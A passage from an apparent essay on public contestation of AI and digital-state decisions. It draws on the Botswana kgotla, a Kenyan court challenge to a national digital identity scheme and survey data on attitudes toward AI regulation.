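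The survey can't show what most Africans think, because nine in ten respondents had a degree, 46 worked outside Africa, and most had links to two workshops on trust in AI. It also asked about trust, not how people want to complain.

What people do is better evidence. Botswana's villages have long held a *kgotla*, a public meeting where people can question the chief, although women were traditionally excluded. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, joined other groups in challenging a national digital identity scheme in court. In January 2020 the High Court stopped the government from collecting DNA and location data for the scheme, and allowed the rest only under proper regulations. The Nubians acted as a community while using a court and a constitution. Glukhin and Chen Guojiang also objected without needing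 a European theory.

Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were about as worried about the risks of AI as people in advanced ones (78 and 79 per cent), even though they trusted it more. Most people thought AI needed regulation in every country surveyed except India, where the figure was 48 per cent.

The criticism is more convincing when it is about how people contest decisions. An online complaint form suits someone who is used to dealing with officials alone. Elsewhere, a respected go-between, a public meeting or a joint complaint from a whole village may work better, and the same might be true for many claimants in Rotterdam. But a government that rejects every kind of objection as foreign should have to explain why it needs the police to stop its own citizens from objecting.
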